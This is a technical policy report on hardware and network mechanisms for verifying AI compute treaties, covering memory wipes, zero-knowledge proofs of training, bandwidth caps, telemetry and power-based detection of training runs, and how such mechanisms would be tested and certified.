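The CPU in Amodo's test server can compute 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 within a one-millisecond deadline. Amodo therefore arranged the calculation so that recreating a number takes at least 65,536 hashes. This is only 1.6 times what the CPU can do by the deadline, so a prover with a hidden, faster hashing device might recreate numbers in time and pass. The verifier could demand more hashes per number, but the wipe would then take longer.

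It can take a long time already. In one version, filling 130 gigabytes meant computing about 2,000 times as many numbers as the memory could hold, which would have taken 61 hours. Amodo shortened this greatly by dividing the memory into sections. It also had to correct its first published times, which had left out part of the security requirement. The corrected results are:

| Hardware | Result | Basis |
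|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi, a hobby computer with 2 GB of memory | over 1,900 MB erased | measured |
| one 1-terabyte disk | about 1 hour 35 minutes | measured |
| server tray with Nvidia's GB200, without disks | 43 minutes | scaled up from smaller tests |
| GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk | more than 24 hours | scaled up from the disk test |

The disk was slow because it could not sustain its advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes a second, and it averaged about 160 over the whole terabyte. A daily wipe of 43 minutes would take up 3% of an operator's machine time, and a weekly wipe of 24 hours would take up 14%. Amodo is therefore looking at data centers that keep their disks apart from the accelerators.

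A deadline of one millisecond also doesn't stop a server from fetching the answer from its neighbour, which takes only one or two microseconds by the estimate in *A system overview*. The operator would have to wipe all connected machines at once or disconnect them from each other. A much shorter deadline might help, but nobody has shown that a timing test can tell one server's memory from its neighbour's.

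Some memory can't be wiped because the machine needs it to run the operating system that carries out the wipe. Amodo aims to leave less than one gigabyte unwiped. If 1,000 trays each kept one gigabyte, the prover could store a model with 500 billion parameters across them, at two bytes per parameter. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

Regular wipes could make secret training much harder, because the prover would lose its half-trained model each time unless it had hidden a copy. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that verification research should focus on frequent wipes, highly accurate recomputation, and reliable proofs of what machines compute and hold in memory. It predicts that training would hardly slow without these measures. It expresses less confidence that they would work once AI systems can quickly invent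 new training methods, because those methods might tolerate the restrictions.

### Transcripts of training

Checking training is harder than checking answers because a run can last months and each step depends on the one before. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers keep a transcript of each run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the weights. The chips would occasionally record a hash of the weights they were working on. An inspector could later match these hashes to a transcript and rerun short stretches of the training to check that one saved version of the weights leads to the next.

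*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of what data produced a model. Such a proof could show how much data and compute went into the model and whether the data included a particular harmful source.

Rounding is a bigger problem in training than in inference because small differences can build up from step to step. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes how a trainer and an auditor with different GPUs can control these differences. An auditor who challenges the result retrains the model from the start, and both sides store hashes of the weights along the way. They then compare their hashes from the halfway point. If these match, the dispute lies in the second half of the run, and otherwise it lies in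 the first. They keep halving the range until they reach the disputed step, which takes about 20 comparisons for a run of a million steps. But since the auditor has to repeat the whole run first, challenging a frontier model's training means paying for it twice.

Cankaya's exact replay covers only inference, because training software more often uses routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Developers can replace these routines with repeatable but slower ones. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reports a slowdown of 1.6–8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. When several chips share the work within each layer of a model, as in many large runs, repeatable arithmetic reduces the bandwidth between them by 64–89%. The paper proposes a new routine to avoid this loss, but nobody has built it.

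A reply in the online discussion of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute* recommends checking inference first. Until methods for checking training are ready, inspectors would rely on audits of finished models.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) applies this to training. A developer commits to a model and a dataset, then proves that it trained the model correctly on that dataset without revealing anything else about either.

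These proofs could replace the closed facility. The prover would compute each proof on its own machines, and the verifier would check it without handling confidential data. Neither side would have to trust the other's cluster or worry that all three clusters shared a flaw. *A system overview* treats this as a backup plan. The verifier would still need taps and memory wipes, because a proof about declared work does not rule out undeclared work.

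The main obstacle is the computation needed to produce a proof. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. Processing the tokens takes about 5 × 10¹³ operations, which the chip can do in less than half a second at 40% of its peak speed, so the proof takes nearly 2,000 times as long. Another system, VeriLoRA, needed about 250 seconds to prove a single step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) for a model of the same size. For full training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proofs would multiply the computation by about 500,000.

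Proving only a sample of requests reduces the computation needed to verify inference. At zkLLM's speed, 100 GPUs in a data center of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day. *A system overview* calculates that if every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests were false. A model 100 times larger would need ten times as many GPUs for the same confidence, assuming proof time keeps growing as slowly as it has in tests so far.

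Existing proofs also cover a slightly different calculation from the one the chip performed, because the model's arithmetic must first be converted to integers. The result may therefore not match the recorded output exactly.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argued in June 2026 that both obstacles come from the way researchers have built these systems and are not fundamental. In their design, the developer trains on ordinary GPUs and commits to intermediate results as it goes, while taps record the traffic between servers. When an auditor picks a step, the developer repeats it on GPUs and proves only that randomly chosen numbers in the result are right. The proof follows the chip's own rounding rules, so the developer doesn't have to convert the numbers to integers.

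With 4,605 random numbers, the auditor is almost certain to notice if 1% or more of a result is wrong. But if only 0.01% is wrong, the chance falls to about 37%. A developer can break a rule on total compute only by doing a lot of undeclared work, so the design is better for enforcing such rules than for finding small, deliberate changes to a model.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add about 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters. Most of the increase comes from making the arithmetic repeatable. They take that figure from the test on eight GPUs, whereas a training run of that size used 16,384. The estimate leaves out the extra overhead when chips share the work within a layer. The design also does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, both of which are important for frontier models.

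Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months and list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving in zero knowledge that backpropagation, the calculation that determines how each training step changes the weights, was done correctly. They say nobody has yet done this for a model with even a million parameters, and that they would have to redesign the scheme if it turns out to be infeasible.

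## Telling training from inference by bandwidth and power

To repeat a prover's work, a verifier needs access to the prover's models and its customers' data, even if only inside a closed facility. A verifier who only wants to know whether chips are training a model or running one may need much less. Training and inference differ in how much data the chips exchange and how their power draw varies, and both can be measured without revealing what the data contain. The verifier can cap the bandwidth between groups of chips to make large training runs impractical, or measure traffic and power to recognise training.

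### Why training needs more bandwidth

In a large training run, many groups of accelerators each hold a copy of the model and process different text. At each step, every group works out a gradient, a list with one correction for each weight, and the groups average their gradients before they continue. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each:

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB per step

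140 GB ÷ 100 MB per second = 1,400 seconds ≈ 23 minutes

A step normally takes seconds. Over links capped at 100 MB a second, a run of 100,000 steps would take more than four years.

Copies of a model that answer requests don't need to communicate with each other. They only receive prompts and send answers, at two to four bytes per token, so the same link could carry at least 25 million tokens a second.

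Scher and Thiergart compared training and inference traffic for Llama 3.1 405B on groups of 128 H100s. In training, each group would have to send and receive 131 GB a second. In inference, it would take in about 85 KB of text a second, roughly 1.5 million times less. A developer could reduce the training traffic by giving each group a few layers of the model instead of a whole copy. For each token, a group would then pass on 16,384 numbers as intermediate results and get as many corrections back. That is still about 30,000 times the size of the token.

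### Where to put the cap

In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed the "fixed set", a small group of chips that have fast links to each other but are hard to connect to other chips. A limit that the manufacturer builds into the hardware is hard to undo but applies only to new chips.

Scher and Thiergart would use special networking equipment to add the limit to existing data centers. A physical switch on each group would allow either 400 Gb/s or only 1 Mb/s, and inspectors and cameras could check its position without seeing any data. Inspectors would also have to monitor the supply of cables, in case someone substituted faster ones. A government could easily reverse this arrangement if large training runs became safe, or if it decided to abandon the treaty. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* mentions the even simpler measure of unplugging the cables between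 racks.

Honest operators sometimes need more bandwidth. Loading the Llama model at 1 Mb/s would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing the fast setting occasionally, for instance once every 48 hours. A cheater could exchange gradients then, but at 6.2 seconds per step, as in their example, each group would already have trained alone for about 28,000 steps, far more than the few hundred in the experiments they cite.

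Amodo Design's prototype uses a data processing unit, a network card that has its own processor, to cap the bandwidth of a single server tray. The card only has to restrict the amount of traffic, which is much easier than hashing it. MIRI considers the prototype a success but reports no measurements from it.

### MIRI's experiments

MIRI published its own tests in July 2026. The tests used two servers, each with two A100 accelerators, joined by 100 Gb/s Ethernet. One of the training runs used DiLoCo, a method designed to reduce communication by having each server train its own copy of the model for many steps, here 500, before the servers average their changes.

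| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, models with 8 billion and 3.7 billion parameters | 2–3 GB a second |
| DiLoCo training, 8 billion parameters | none most of the time, with peaks of 150–200 MB a second |
| Generating images | peaks of about 700 KB a second |
| Answering text requests, 70 billion parameters | about 10 KB a second |

Generating video needed less communication than generating images. MIRI concluded that a threshold of 1 MB a second separates training from inference on this equipment, and an alarm at that level easily detected the peaks of the DiLoCo run.

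Detecting a training run is easier than slowing it down. MIRI expects a hard limit of 1 MB a second to keep training runs from finishing in a reasonable time, but it reports no run under such a limit. Its traffic figures show roughly what the limit would do. The ordinary run sent over 10 terabytes at about 2 GB a second, which takes around an hour and a half. At 1 MB a second, it would take about 116 days. The DiLoCo run sent only about 100 GB, which would take 28 hours at that rate. This is about 20 times as long as the ordinary run took without a limit, well short of the hundredfold slowdown that MIRI calls prohibitive. If the prover also compressed the data a hundredfold, sending it would take 17 minutes, so the limit would hardly slow the run.

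MIRI describes its monitor as "trivially spoofable", because it is software running on the prover's own machines. It takes a reading only every 15 seconds, so a prover could send data between readings until a separate alarm detected more than 2 GB in an hour. The test machines also differed from a frontier data center, because the links inside each server were about 20 times slower than usual and there were only four accelerators, too few to show how a model spread over dozens of them behaves.

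### How low the cap can be

Scher and Thiergart had allowed for methods like DiLoCo. They cite experiments suggesting that groups can exchange updates a hundred times less often without much loss, and that developers can compress each update about a hundredfold. Together, these reductions would cut what the Llama run needs from 131 GB a second per group to 13.1 MB. Scher and Thiergart therefore proposed a cap about a hundred times lower still, at 1 Mb/s (0.125 MB a second). They consider the estimate rough, partly because the compression result comes from fine-tuning rather than full training.

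A cap this low may be too tight for current inference hardware. MIRI estimates that a group of 72 recent GPUs serving a large model could need 1.4 MB a second for text alone, which is more than its own threshold. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design by a company that is developing such a system, allows for customers who send many images. It estimates that their requests could bring in 30 to 60 MB a second per rack, and sets the cap at 125 MB. The three limits differ by a factor of a thousand:

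| Group of accelerators | Cap per second | Time to send 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 128 H100s | 0.125 MB | 13 days |
| 2 A100s | 1 MB | 39 hours |
| 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack | 125 MB | 19 minutes |

Lucid Computing relies on two further obstacles to training. It would give each group, or pod, only enough memory to run today's largest models, which it puts at 6 trillion parameters. Training a model ten times larger would require the memory of about 36 pods, which would have to exchange intermediate results constantly. A router that both sides control would also send every incoming message to a random pod, so most of these results would reach the wrong one.

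Lucid Computing estimates that training the larger model would take at least 350 times as many GPU-hours as usual. A run that normally needs 32,000 GPUs for three months would take 720,000 GPUs about four years. In the same analysis, an operator who decides which pods share a router could reduce the multiple to about 25, so auditors would have to reassign the pods at random. An AI research tool produced the analysis, and nobody has built or attacked the system.

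These obstacles do not apply to smaller models. Lucid Computing assumes eight bytes of memory per parameter, so training a model with 405 billion parameters would take about 3.2 terabytes. A pod has 13.5 terabytes, so each pod could hold a complete copy and exchange updates rarely. If Scher and Thiergart's savings are achievable, the exchange would use about a tenth of the permitted bandwidth. Random routing would also hinder training less, because every pod needs the same averaged update. Lucid Computing leaves models of this size outside its main claim. It says that the cap and the router would still prevent pods from training them together efficiently, but that seems wrong given these figures.

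Frequent memory wipes could interrupt such training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls for a wipe every few minutes unless other checks become much stronger, but Amodo's wipe of a single server tray would take far longer.

### Large groups and reinforcement learning

A bandwidth cap between groups of chips does not limit training inside a group. Inference on the largest models needs big groups, since even the 405-billion-parameter Llama does not fit on eight H100s at two bytes per parameter. Scher and Thiergart chose groups of 128 chips, and Lucid Computing chose a rack of 72 newer ones. By Lucid Computing's figures, one such rack can perform 2.9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second in training, so it would reach a treaty limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 40 days without using the capped link. Bandwidth caps are therefore better suited to limits of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ operations,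 which a single rack would need more than ten years to reach.

Reinforcement learning is harder to stop. A model produces many answers, a program or another model scores them, and a relatively small amount of training adjusts the weights to favour the better answers. Most of the work is inference, which the cap is meant to allow. Dozens of groups could send their answers as ordinary text to a single group that did the training. The other groups would need the new weights from time to time. At 1 MB a second, a full set for a model with 70 billion parameters would take 39 hours to arrive.

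Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the rest unchanged, could shorten the transfer time. If the additional weights were 1% of the model's size, they would arrive in 23 minutes. MIRI concedes that bandwidth limits may not work against either method and leaves the question to future work. A treaty that relied on bandwidth caps alone could therefore miss much of what makes new frontier models more capable.

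### Recognising training from a chip's own readings

A verifier could also watch for signs of training without restricting the network. Ansari reports that classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into categories, have identified AI training with 95% accuracy from power draw, network traffic, and how busy the processors and their memory were. The classifiers learned from the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which covers ten kinds of model. The users in that dataset were not hiding anything. In April 2026, Ansari found no systematic test against deliberate disguise and no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power draw.

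Two months later, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) presented such a test. Nvidia's management software already reports nine readings for each GPU, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. Rahman and Tajdari recorded these once a second in 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. In a data center where 1,000 of 100,000 GPUs were secretly training, it would flag about 990 of them, along with about 3,000 that weren't training. Watching each GPU for longer should reduce the errors, unless the same legitimate job keeps triggering them.

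Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognise them. They tried 20 families of disguise, such as slowing the chip down, imitating cryptocurrency mining, and mixing each training step with up to 20 times as much inference. To see how the classifier would handle an unfamiliar disguise, they trained it on all the families but one and tested it on the one left out. On average it was right 92.2% of the time.

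The most effective disguises relied on knowledge of the classifier. It analysed readings in blocks of at least five seconds, so one disguise placed four seconds of training across the boundary between two blocks, leaving little in either. Another ran a copy of the classifier and paused training whenever the copy came closer to detecting it. Such tricks escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After retraining on similar tricks, the classifier detected 43–87% of the new ones. Detection was much better when disguised training was spread over several GPUs, at 99.6% or more, though no test used more than eight.

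Rahman and Tajdari believe that physics gives the verifier an advantage. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it in inference, and the extra energy this uses must be detectable somewhere. But a verifier can use that ratio only with a trustworthy count of the tokens the chip processed, because a GPU that trains on one million tokens may use about as much energy as one that reads three million.

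All these results assume the readings are genuine. A prover who controls the software could forge or replay them, so Rahman and Tajdari call for readings that the owner can't alter, protected much as attestation reports are. Such protected readings don't exist yet.

### A probe on the power cable

The verifier can avoid relying on the chip's own readings by measuring its current from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around an H200's power cable and took about ten million measurements a second for five seconds at a time. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. For models it had not seen, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. Accuracy was still about 95% with 38,000 measurements a second, so the equipment need not be as fast as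 theirs.

The clearest sign of training is the moment when the chip changes the model's weights. It spends that time mostly moving data to and from memory, so its power draw dips. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways to hide the dip and measured how much training speed each one cost. The detection rates are 95% intervals:

| Disguise | Detected by a classifier that had seen no disguises | Detected by one that had seen the other three | Training speed lost |
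|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the weight update into small pieces | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowing the work down | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing in inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| LoRA mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

Adding a rule that checks for a single deep dip raised detection of the last disguise to at least 98%. But Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, so the result does not show how well the rule would detect a new one.

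The recordings of inference also cover only the reading of prompts, not the writing of answers. Memory speed is the main limit on a chip both when it writes answers and when it updates weights, so training and inference may look more alike than the 97% suggests. Every training recording also contained at least one complete update. If a larger model takes more than five seconds per step, a five-second recording could miss the update, and the verifier would have to record for longer.

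The slowdown from disguising a run would not deter a state. Losing 28–69% of its speed makes a run take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long, whereas designers of bandwidth caps aim for a hundredfold slowdown. The verifier would also need guards or inspectors to keep the probe in place, and protection against an owner who adds a device to smooth out the current. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only changes to the program, not added hardware.

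A cap and a classifier could still cover some of each other's gaps. The cap would push a cheater toward training inside one group of chips, where a classifier could look for it, and Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that training on several chips at once is hard to disguise. Nobody has tested either classifier on reinforcement learning or on a full rack behind a bandwidth cap.

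## Designing and testing a new mechanism

Most of the mechanisms described so far are designs, simulations or prototypes that have never faced a determined cheater. To turn one into equipment that a rival government would accept, engineers have to state the claim it will check, specify the adversary and its budget, and choose where in the data center to put it. They then build a small demonstrator and measure how well it works. The mechanism is worth certifying and deploying only after outsiders have attacked it and the engineers have fixed the flaws those attacks exposed.

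Baker and colleagues recommend a similar order, with pilot programs first, then attacks by world-class experts, then manufacture. They want to save the later steps for designs that are ready, because the organisations that can carry them out have little time to spare. Late repairs are also expensive or impossible. The first code a chip runs is often fixed in its memory at the factory, so no update can repair a flaw in it. Researchers have found such flaws in Apple's devices.

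### Stating the claim and the adversary

The claim made for a new mechanism must be narrow enough to measure. Cankaya and colleagues require their Secure Gateway Device to capture all traffic entering and leaving the data center. The prover must be unable to hide significant amounts of information in that traffic, and the verifier must learn nothing except hashes. The device must also support at least 100,000 accelerators and add as little delay as possible. They also list what the device will not do, such as find hidden data centers or block radio signals, so that other equipment can cover those gaps.

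"Significant amounts" still needs a number. Suppose the treaty's aim is that nobody can secretly copy a model with 70 billion parameters out of the building within a year. At two bytes per parameter:

140 GB × 8 bits ÷ 31.6 million seconds ≈ 35,000 bits a second

Any leak below 35 kilobits a second is then acceptable, which gives the engineers a limit to test against. A treaty also meant to stop short secret messages would need a much lower limit.

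The description of the adversary should include its budget and its collaborators. In ordinary computer security, defenders can usually trust somebody, such as the chip's designer or the cloud company. Under a treaty between rivals, the designer, the manufacturer, the cloud company and the user may all be working together against the verifier. Several security experts whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said this differs from the threats they normally consider.

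Engineers can practise by proving an easier claim, such as which version of a model is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted in May, describes this proof as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. An AI company may want it to detect tampering by its own staff, and Anthropic has committed to developing a prototype. A pilot would show whether the equipment works in a real data center. It would reveal less about security, because a company that wants the mechanism to succeed has no reason to look for ways around it.

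### Lead times by layer

The choice of layer largely determines how soon a mechanism can be in use. An informal estimate from 2026, based on its author's own experience and on conversations with semiconductor companies, gives these lead times:

| Layer | Lead time | Can it reach chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and other software | a few weeks, more realistically one to two months | yes, if the owner installs it |
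| Circuit board | a few months to add a small controller; longer if the change affects the memory | only by replacing or modifying the board |
| The chip itself | more than two years | no |

One suggestion is to put a small controller on the circuit board that hashes the weights sent to the chip and keeps a list of the hashes. A chip that only runs finished models would load at most a few thousand different sets of weights. Training changes the weights constantly, so a very long list would suggest that the chip had been used for training.

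The figure for firmware looks optimistic for any mechanism that has to resist attack, since Petrie allowed six months for a robust version of offline licensing. The figure for chips agrees better with other estimates. Ansari cites work by Onni Aarne and colleagues, who expect leading chip companies to need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms. The figure also fits Nvidia's schedule. Nvidia plans to release Feynman, the generation after Rubin, in 2028, and Feynman is the earliest generation that could include a chip change requested in 2026. The first models trained on Blackwell chips appeared about a year after the chips did, so a frontier model trained on altered Feynman chips is unlikely to appear before 2029. These estimates all come from outside the manufacturers, which might move faster under government pressure or refuse to delay a product at all.

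Aarne and colleagues add another four years for the new chips to become widespread, for a total of between five and a half and eight years. A project that began at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments can impose a new chip design now because so few companies make advanced chips, but Ansari estimates that this leverage could fade by about 2032 in a pessimistic case or 2036 in an optimistic one. O'Gara and colleagues conclude from the long lead times that research cannot wait until a government asks for a mechanism.

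### Chips already sold

A mechanism built into new chips doesn't cover chips already in use. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion. Nvidia shipped about that many data center GPUs in 2023. At the same price, replacing the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count would cost about $600 billion.

Waiting for the old chips to become unimportant would also be risky. If the number of AI chips doubled every year and every new one had the mechanism, the older chips would be only 6% of the total after four years. But there would still be up to 20 million of them, far more than a secret training run needs.

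For these chips, the practical choices are firmware updates and equipment outside the chip. O'Gara and colleagues point out that some mechanisms need only new firmware or drivers, because the chips already have features such as secure boot. An update is cheap, but it cannot fix weaknesses in the hardware, and the owner may refuse to install it. The network taps that Cankaya describes avoid both problems. Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors more access can often substitute for equipment that isn't ready. A government that needs to act quickly could therefore begin with inspectors and taps while chip designers work on the next generation.

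### Ansari's ratings of 20 mechanisms

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware-level mechanisms by how close they are to use. The scale has four levels, adapted from technology readiness levels, which run from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for a system in routine operation:

| Rating | Readiness level | What exists | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | working prototypes or products | cloud providers' billing records, physical inspection, export controls |
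| Near-term | 4–6 | no fundamental research needed, only engineering | location checks in software, chip registries |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | plausible designs without working prototypes | on-chip metering, proofs of training, guarantee processors |
| Speculative | 1 | concepts with no clear way to build them | training runs that start only when several governments sign |

Ansari then judged how useful each mechanism would be in four settings, from domestic regulation to a treaty among many states. Domestic regulators can rely mostly on records that cloud providers already keep, but a treaty requires stronger evidence. Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms most needed for treaties are also the least mature.

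The ratings suggest some exceptions. Ansari names six mechanisms as the core of treaty verification. Four (metering, proofs of training, guarantee processors and off-switches) still require research, but physical inspection can be deployed now, and controls on the chip supply chain are partly in place. Chip registries and power monitoring also rate highly for treaties and are fairly mature. Negotiators could therefore already count chips and visit buildings, and the finding applies mainly to mechanisms that would show what a chip has computed.

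Ansari based the ratings on a literature review and did not test any of the mechanisms. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious assessment. No panel of experts checked the results, and secret work by companies or intelligence agencies may be further along.

A high rating also does not mean that a mechanism can withstand an attack. Ansari rates software that recognises AI training as deployable now if operators cooperate, but only near-term if they try to evade it. Remote attestation is near-term as a commercial product but still needs research before it can resist attacks by a state. Anyone who looks only at the more favourable rating for each mechanism will overestimate what a treaty could rely on. Ansari advises legislators to fund research on mechanisms at the two lower levels before writing rules that assume they exist.

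### Methods of testing

Baker and colleagues describe four steps for each part of a system, from the silicon to the software. The maker discloses the design, the parties confirm that the real device matches it, they search the design for weaknesses, and they repair or work around what they find. Without the second step, engineers could be testing the wrong object. This step is difficult for firmware, which produces the report on itself, because malicious firmware could leave itself out. Inspectors may have to open some chips and read the memory that holds the first code to run.

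Functional tests check that the device does its job. For a network tap, engineers send a known file through the link and compare the tap's hash with one they computed themselves. A computer can run millions of such tests, but they cover only the inputs somebody thought of. Fuzzing extends this coverage by generating huge numbers of random or malformed inputs. In *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, Islam, Tabassum and colleagues describe a fuzzer that looks for timing leaks in a processor's design before manufacturing.

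A formal proof covers every possible input. Engineers state the required property mathematically, such as that only hashes can leave through the verifier's cable, and a computer checks a proof that the design always satisfies it. Proofs become very difficult as designs grow, because each additional bit of memory doubles the number of possible states. The Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, and people found more than 1,000 security flaws in it within a few years. Baker and colleagues suggest a much smaller operating system built only for verification, citing seL4, an operating system that came with a proof of correctness in 2009. Designers can also make proofs easier by putting the most sensitive tasks, such as comparing two hashes, into a small separate component.

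Even a complete proof covers only the design. It assumes that the factory built the circuits correctly and that they behave normally, which they may not do if somebody disturbs the power supply. Engineers therefore also run fault tests, in which they vary the voltage, disrupt the clock signal or fire a laser at the chip to see whether it skips a security check. In a side-channel test, they might record the device's power draw thousands of times while it processes one fixed input, then again with random inputs. A consistent difference between the two sets of recordings shows that the power draw reveals something about the data.

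These tests work best against known attacks. For example, Islam and colleagues mention a tool that checks designs for vulnerability to faults but may miss new ways of causing them. They also find that security researchers have concentrated on GPUs and done little work on chips such as Google's TPUs, and that no standard platform exists for testing the security of AI accelerators. Without one, different laboratories' results for the same chip may not be comparable.

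Red teams, groups of experts who try to break the device by any means, are the best protection against unfamiliar attacks. Their success depends heavily on who is on the team, and open designs help them. One interviewee told Baker and colleagues about a hardware laboratory that does 90% of its red teaming on open-source systems, because these systems are easier to study and their developers are more willing to make changes.

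### Certification and the friendly owner

A certificate shows a buyer that an independent laboratory has tested a product against a published standard. FIPS 140-3 is the US and Canadian standard for equipment that holds cryptographic keys. It replaces the standard used to certify the ENFORCER SRX1 server. FIPS 140-3 has four security levels. At Level 2, opening the device must leave a trace, and at Level 4, the device must respond to penetration from any direction.

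The standard is meant to stop outsiders from stealing an operator's keys. It is designed for authorised operators who want their keys kept secret, but a verifier has to worry about the operator. The manufacturer also chooses and pays the laboratory. A certificate covers a specific version of the product, so a manufacturer that fixes a flaw may need another review.

Common Criteria is an international framework for evaluating product security. The developer specifies in a document what the product protects, against whom, and under what assumptions, and a laboratory tests the product against that document. Two products certified at the same level can therefore have met very different requirements. The usual profile for network devices assumes that the device is physically protected and that its administrator is trustworthy. A network tap could pass that evaluation and still be useless in a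 rival's data center, where those assumptions may not hold.

Profiles for smart cards are a better starting point because they cover attackers who have the card. Evaluators score each attack by the time, skill, equipment, access and knowledge of the design that it requires. A profile for verification equipment could use the same scoring and also cover attacks by an owner with thousands of spare devices. China is not part of the arrangement under which countries recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates, so the two sides would also need a separate agreement on whose laboratories' evaluations to accept.

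The methods make very different assumptions about the owner:

| Method | What it assumes about the owner |
|---|---|
| Functional test | uses the device as instructed |
| Formal proof | may send any input, but leaves the hardware alone |
| Fault and side-channel tests | attacks the hardware, mostly in known ways |
| Red team | does whatever the team's instructions permit |
| FIPS 140-3 | is an honest operator protecting its own keys |
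| Common Criteria | varies with the developer's document |

### A test plan for one network tap

Suppose engineers have built a demonstrator of a gateway that records the traffic on a 400 Gb/s link at the edge of a data center. The pass thresholds below are examples, and the parties to a treaty would have to negotiate the real ones.

| Property | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Missed traffic | fill the link with packets of every size | fewer than 1 packet in 11 million unrecorded |
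| Added delay | run the same jobs with and without the gateway | at most 10 milliseconds for 99.9% of packets |
| False alarms | check honest traffic while causing ordinary faults | none in 300,000 checks |
| Resistance to attack | give a red team $2 million and six months | no undetected leak above the limit |

The claim determines the first pass mark. If the gateway missed 0.1% of the traffic, the prover could send 400 megabits a second unrecorded and copy the 140-gigabyte model in 47 minutes. A leak of 35 kilobits a second is about one part in 11 million of the link's capacity. If the engineers send 34 million packets and the gateway records them all, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 11 million. With 9,000-byte packets, sending them takes about six seconds.

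Six seconds of testing would be enough only if the gateway missed packets at random. But a device tends to miss packets when it is overloaded, and a cheater would overload it on purpose. In Amodo Design's tests, no hash function kept up with packets of 512 bytes or less. Engineers should therefore search for the worst mixture of packet sizes and connections, then test the gateway on it for days. They can also build the gateway to block any packet it has no time to record, so that an overload slows down the prover's traffic instead of leaving a gap in the record. A passive splitter cannot block packets, so the recording equipment behind it would at least have to count the ones it missed.

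An average would hide the delays that matter most. VIAVI, which makes network testing equipment, recommends measuring the slowest 5%, 1% and 0.1% of packets, and the time whole jobs take. In training, thousands of accelerators wait for the slowest message before continuing. If 1,000 links each delay a message in one step out of 1,000, about 63% of steps will have at least one late message. A pass mark of 10 milliseconds therefore suits a gateway at the boundary, where people are waiting for text, but not a tap between accelerators.

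### A hundred false alarms a day

Suppose the verifier uses the records to check each of 100,000 chips once a day, and that the check wrongly reports an honest chip 0.1% of the time:

100,000 × 0.001 = 100 false alarms a day

If each alarm takes two hours to investigate, the verifier needs 25 inspectors working eight-hour days, and they might never find a violation. If violations occur on ten chips and the check detects nine of them, only 8% of the roughly 109 alarms are real. Inspectors will be tempted to dismiss the next alarm, and the prover can explain away any real violation as another false alarm.

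A second check reduces false alarms if the errors are independent. When the verifier investigates only chips that fail both checks, false alarms drop to one every ten days. But a damaged cable will probably cause both checks to fail. Requiring two failures also catches fewer cheaters, since a check that catches a cheater 90% of the time will catch it twice only 81% of the time. A prover who expects the second check may behave properly for it, so the verifier should run it on records the prover has already committed to.

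The verifier could also ignore single alarms and watch the daily total. If false alarms averaged 100 a day, the total would vary by about ten either way by chance, so the verifier might investigate only when it exceeded 130. Around 20 cheating chips could then go unnoticed. Twenty H100s would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so missing them might be acceptable under a treaty on large training runs, but perhaps not under one against stealing a small, dangerous model.

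Engineers can estimate the error rate only by exposing the demonstrator to the faults that occur in a real data center. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have 48 hardware failures a day at the failure rate that Cankaya and colleagues take from Meta's training of Llama 3. Testers should therefore unplug cables, restart servers and corrupt data while the checks run.

The error rate must be below one in 100,000 to reduce false alarms to one a day, and showing this with 95% confidence takes 300,000 checks without an error. A demonstrator with eight accelerators would need more than a century to complete these checks if engineers checked each accelerator once a day, but 26 days if they checked each one every minute.

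### A red team with a fixed budget

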